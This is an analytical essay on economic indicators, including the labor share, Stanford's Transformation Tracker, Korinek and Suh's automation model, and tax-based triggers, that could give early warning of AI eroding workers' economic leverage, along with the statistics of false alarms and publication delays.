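
Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean a point after which advances in computing make economic growth keep accelerating. He considers it reached when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year. It could happen if firms can easily substitute computers and software for other inputs. They would then shift toward the input that improves fastest, and since machines can help make more machines, growth would keep accelerating.

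Nordhaus derived six tests from this idea and applied them to US data. The readings come from his January 2017 revision.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Reading |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous, too close to one to tell |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative, lower than at its peak in the 1950s |
| Capital share rising | Positive, up by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
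| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative, the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Computers and software a rising share of capital | Positive, but slow |
| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | Negative, no broad sign of it outside information technology |

In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when the capital share passes about 80 percent. At the pace since 2000, 0.47 percentage points a year, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test implied a wait of more than a century, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

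The record lows in the labor share barely change that date. Nordhaus counts all income except workers' compensation as capital income, so the latest BLS figure implies a capital share of 47.3 percent. At 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2096. But the labor share has fallen by about 1.7 points a year since early 2025, and at that pace the date would be about 2045. Six quarters are too few to establish a new trend, but the fifty-year gap between the two dates shows that a straight-line forecast is of little use when the pace may be changing.

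These tests also measure explosive growth rather than lost influence. In Nordhaus's simulation, pay eventually grows by 200 percent a year while capital takes almost all income. Workers would be extremely rich, but firms would hardly need them. His 2015 draft used faster wage growth as one of the signs of explosive growth.

People could also lose leverage without any unusual growth. If an AI system does a job for slightly less than a person did, output barely rises, yet the employer no longer needs the person. Most of the six tests would stay negative even if this happened across the economy.

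Nordhaus expects a collapse in labor's share of income to "flash warning signals" early enough for people to consider how society should work afterward. Whether the warning would come in time depends on how the indicators are built and how quickly the collapse comes.

### How Stanford's tracker rates the evidence

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) turns three of Nordhaus's tests into a monthly scoreboard and adds other measures. The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, and the ratio of capital to output because rapid automation could raise or lower it. It also left out unmeasured productivity because it lacked regular data.

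The July 2026 edition rated 12 US series.

| Rating | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; the network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and its highest value in any sector |

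To rate a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and measures how far the series usually departs from that trend and for how long. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, using random variation of the same kind. The lab compares the average of the past year's actual data with the same average in each simulation. An actual average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages is strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile is evidence against transformation, and anything else is neutral.

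The most important choice is where to center the simulated paths. The lab centers them on the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year. Suppose a capital share was 40 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s. If 95 percent of the simulated values lie below 43.3 percent, the series reaches the cut-off in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2026 it stands at 44.8 percent and is rated "strong", although it has only continued its old trend. If the lab had extended the trend to 2026 instead, 44.8 percent would be the middle of the range and the rating would be neutral.

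The lab deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence. This makes sense for measuring how far the economy has moved toward relying on capital, but not for judging whether AI has changed anything. The lab's notes describe both "strong" series as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither rating shows a break since AI spread.

Centering on 2010 can also hide a real change. Suppose another series fell from 40 to 37.3 percent between 2010 and 2019, then rose by 0.6 points a year. With the same cut-off of 43.3 percent, it would take ten years to reach a "strong" rating. Publishing a second rating based on the extended trend would show the reversal much sooner.

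### How often would the tracker raise a false alarm?

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each series would have a 5 percent chance of a "strong" rating. If the 12 series were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^12 = 46 percent

The chance of two or more strong signals, as in July, would be 12 percent. A single strong signal is therefore weak evidence, and two are only somewhat better.

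The series are not independent, however. Output growth and productivity growth tend to rise together, as do energy use and electricity generation. If the 12 series formed four groups of three, and the series within each group always moved together, the chance of at least one strong signal would drop to 19 percent. But each false alarm would appear in three series at once and look more convincing than it was. If all 12 moved together, the chance would be only 5 percent, and 12 strong signals would be no more evidence than one.

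July's mild ratings are some evidence that something has changed. If the 12 series were independent and nothing had changed, six or more would reach the 80th percentile only about 2 percent of the time. Old trends and series that move together make such a result more common, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. In May, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only five series had reached that level. The sixth was real interest rates, which the June edition, then called the *Takeoff Tracker*, still rated neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in any of these months.

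A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. To keep the chance of any false "strong" rating at 5 percent across 12 independent series, the lab would have to move the cut-off from the 95th percentile to about the 99.6th. Suppose AI raised one series by two standard deviations, a large shift relative to its past variation. The present cut-off would detect the change 64 percent of the time, and the stricter one only 26 percent.

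### Two other ways to keep watch

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July 2026, starts earlier in the chain of events. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) expect AI to become more capable and cheaper first, then firms to invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and jobs to change. They chose public data for each stage.

The indicators for the first stage are METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete and the prices of chips and memory. The indicators for the second are technology companies' capital spending, data center construction, and a Census Bureau survey that asks firms about AI use every two weeks. The last group covers productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI; unemployment and labor force participation by age; and layoffs and job openings.

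The early-stage data could give the longest notice, but they measure leverage least directly. METR measures what AI can do, but to use it, a firm also has to pay for the system and fit it into its existing work. Capital spending includes much that has nothing to do with AI. The job data also have gaps, because the note tracks layoffs and openings in the information sector, while many programmers work in professional and technical services. AI also seems to have affected young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs.

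Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase", with no broad displacement of workers yet. They list developments that might signal a shift, such as a widening productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI, but don't specify how wide the gap would have to be to count as a signal. Their list also leaves out the labor share, the tax base and the ownership of capital. A government could come to depend on a few AI companies for its revenue, and none of the data series in the note would show this directly.

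Of the three projects, only the volunteer website *Tracking AI Influence* is about gradual disempowerment. It collects metrics and news on AI's role in the economy, culture and government, including creative work, companionship and decision-making. This scope is much closer to the worry Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the site's introduction gives no rule for when a metric should count as a warning, and AI's growing role doesn't necessarily mean people are losing influence. For example, a city that uses AI to answer residents' complaints faster might become more responsive to them.

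### Why the labor share could fall late and fast

Nordhaus points out that cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none is a different kind of change. The same is true of the airline's dependence on pilots. As long as the plane needs one pilot, that pilot can ground it by refusing to fly, so pilots lose this leverage only when the last job is gone.

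Whole economies might behave similarly if the tasks that AI can't do hold back everything else. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model production as a list of tasks that machines gradually learn to do. While people are scarce relative to machines,

capital income ÷ labor income = (Φ ÷ (1−Φ))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K/L is capital per worker, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. One of the paper's examples has ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2, meaning that tasks are very hard to substitute for each other. The paper also considers a scenario in which machines learn to do all tasks at a steady pace over 20 years. Combining the two, and holding capital constant for simplicity, gives the following path.

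| Year | Tasks machines can do | Output | Average pay | Labor share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 14 | 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 16 | 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 17 | 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 18 | 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 20 | 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

For 14 years, machines take over most of the work while the labor share hardly moves and pay more than quadruples. People do fewer kinds of work, but the work they still do becomes more valuable because so much machine output depends on it. Then too few human tasks remain to keep workers scarce. In one year, the labor share falls by 49 points and pay drops by almost three quarters.

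Firms would also keep investing in machines, which would delay the fall in the labor share and make it steeper. With 100 units of capital per worker instead of ten, the labor share would still be 98 percent when machines could do 95 percent of the tasks. It would drop to 74 percent when they could do 97 percent, and to 1 percent when they could do 99 percent. Korinek and Suh show that wages collapse once machines can do everything, however much people save and invest.

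The US economy doesn't match this example, since its labor share was never close to 100 percent and has been falling for decades. How the labor share falls also depends on the assumptions. With equal amounts of capital and labor and a σ of 0.5, it would give much earlier warning because it would fall more gradually, from 94 percent when machines could do a fifth of the tasks to 69 percent at two fifths and 50 percent at half.

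Korinek and Suh also describe a path that would produce a false alarm. AI automates many office jobs quickly and wages collapse, but a long list of harder tasks remains. Once firms have built enough machines, workers become scarce again and wages recover. While wages are falling, nobody can tell from the labor share alone whether the economy is on this path or headed for full automation.

Growth could be an even later signal. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate future growth with a model based on US automation since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only when machines take over the last "weak links", the tasks that hold back production.

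If they are right, we should expect the ratings for output and productivity on Stanford's tracker to stay neutral for decades, even as people do a shrinking share of the work. If we wait for growth to accelerate, there could be almost no human tasks left by the time it does. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may bring AI's dangers sooner even as they delay its benefits, because breaking one link can do a lot of damage.

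Others expect less time. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come sooner. Current statistics can't settle the disagreement. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that they contain little information about how close the economy is to a rapid shift away from labor. It calls the labor share of AI's own supply chain the most uncertain quantity and says researchers could estimate it with modest effort.

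### What publication delays would cost

Official statistics add a further delay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its revised productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 in December, about two months after the quarter ended. The revision lowered the estimated labor share by nearly 0.2 points, far too little to hide a collapse.

Averaging over several quarters reduces the noise but delays the warning. Suppose officials issue a warning when the average of the last four quarterly labor shares is more than 5 points below its starting level, and each figure comes out two months after the quarter ends. On the 20-year path in the table, the warning would come about two months after the year 16 reading, when the labor share had slipped from 91 to 88 percent. The share would fall below half about 13 months later. That leaves little time to change a tax system, but the warning would arrive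 slightly before pay began to fall.

Korinek and Suh also consider full automation in five years. The same rule would then give its warning about five weeks after the labor share had fallen below half, and the true share by then would be 29 percent. Publishing the data faster would help a little, but the main problem is that almost the entire decline happens within a few quarters.

The delays for other indicators vary widely. The Canaries dashboard's payroll data were about two months old when it launched. The US Treasury reports tax receipts every month, but the OECD's detailed breakdown of tax revenue by type, published in 2025, only covered years through 2023. Estimates of σ can rely on data more than a decade old.

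### Comparing the candidates

The table compares the main indicators. Its second column gives the usual delay before data become available.

| Indicator | Delay | What could cause a false alarm | What it could miss | Channel of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | About two months, plus revisions | Owners relabeling pay as profit; firms raising prices | A few specialists earning most of the wages; a late, sudden fall | Work, and spending indirectly |
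| Elasticity of substitution | Years | Automation that looks like easier substitution | AI taking over tasks while σ stays the same | Work |
| Young workers in AI-exposed jobs | About two months | Interest rates, remote work, the end of a hiring boom | Older workers who keep their jobs but lose bargaining power | Work |
| Accounts of frontier firms | Months | Outsourcing; large investments in new models | Jobs lost at the firms' customers | Work |
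| Length of tasks AI can do | Weeks or months after a model's release | Test tasks that are easier than real jobs | Physical work; whether firms adopt the AI | Work, in the future |
| Taxes on work as a share of revenue | Weeks for US receipts, up to two years for international data | Tariffs; owners changing how they pay themselves | Falling wages in a country that barely taxes profits | Taxes |
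| Distribution of share ownership | Months | Swings in stock prices | Owners losing control of their companies | Assets |
| Transformation Tracker | Monthly updates, but based on yearly averages | Old trends that continue | Lost leverage without faster growth | Mostly work |

No row measures spending directly. A national statistics office could do so by estimating the share of firms' sales that ultimately depends on household purchases, using the same supply-chain data as the network-adjusted capital share. If that share fell steadily while total sales rose, firms would be producing more for each other, for governments and for AI companies, and a consumer boycott would threaten a smaller share of their income.

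Most of the quick indicators cover work, but they are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Higher interest rates can reduce hiring of young programmers but have no effect on METR's tests. Tariffs can lower the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work without changing who gets hired. Indicators with different weaknesses are more useful together than several versions of the labor share, which can all be wrong for the same reason.

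Suppose three indicators are independent, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 64 percent chance of catching a real change. Issuing a warning when any one of them signals a change would give a false alarm 14 percent of the time. Requiring two of the three would cut this to 0.7 percent and still catch 70 percent of real changes, more than any single indicator would. Real indicators are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller, and waiting for a second signal could delay the warning by months.

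### Setting thresholds in advance

Someone can nearly always find another explanation for a bad reading. The latest fall in the labor share might be due to high profits after the pandemic or cautious hiring, or it might disappear when the data are revised, and some of these explanations may be correct. If officials decide beforehand which readings would lead them to act, they can't keep raising the standard of proof as the figures get worse. *I started with a workplace question* calls for such thresholds for decisions as well as income, based on how often AI shapes important choices and how much influence people keep over them.

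The right threshold depends on the action it triggers. If acting too early would cost society $1 billion and acting too late would cost an additional $20 billion, acting is worthwhile once the chance of a real problem exceeds about 5 percent. Governments could therefore take cheap, easily reversed steps, such as collecting better data or setting up a system to tax AI companies, after a single mild signal. Restricting automation would cost far more and should require several strong signals.

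Korinek and Suh's model suggests that such restrictions could keep wages higher by slowing automation, but society would give up a growing fraction of its potential output. Reserving some jobs for people, such as judging and priesthood, can also keep labor scarce if there are enough of these jobs. Both policies require a government willing to put workers' interests ahead of faster growth.

That willingness may weaken as workers are needed less. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of economic leverage to erode political influence as well, so a warning could reach people who can still vote but have little other leverage. A law that takes two years to pass would need a warning at least two years before people lost the power to push it through. On the 20-year path, the labor share was still about 97 percent and pay was still rising two years before the share fell below half, so few voters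 would have seen a reason to worry.

One way around this is to pass the response into law in advance, so that people don't have to win a new political fight when they have the least leverage. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment rises above set levels. A similar law could give every citizen shares in a public investment fund whenever taxes on work fell below a set percentage of federal revenue for a year.

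A later government could still repeal the law, or manipulate the indicator so that it doesn't cross the threshold. For example, it could subsidize jobs that nobody needs and tax the wages. The law would be harder to evade if it relied on several indicators calculated by an independent agency. Its benefits would also need to start early, while people who wanted to keep them still had enough leverage to deter repeal.
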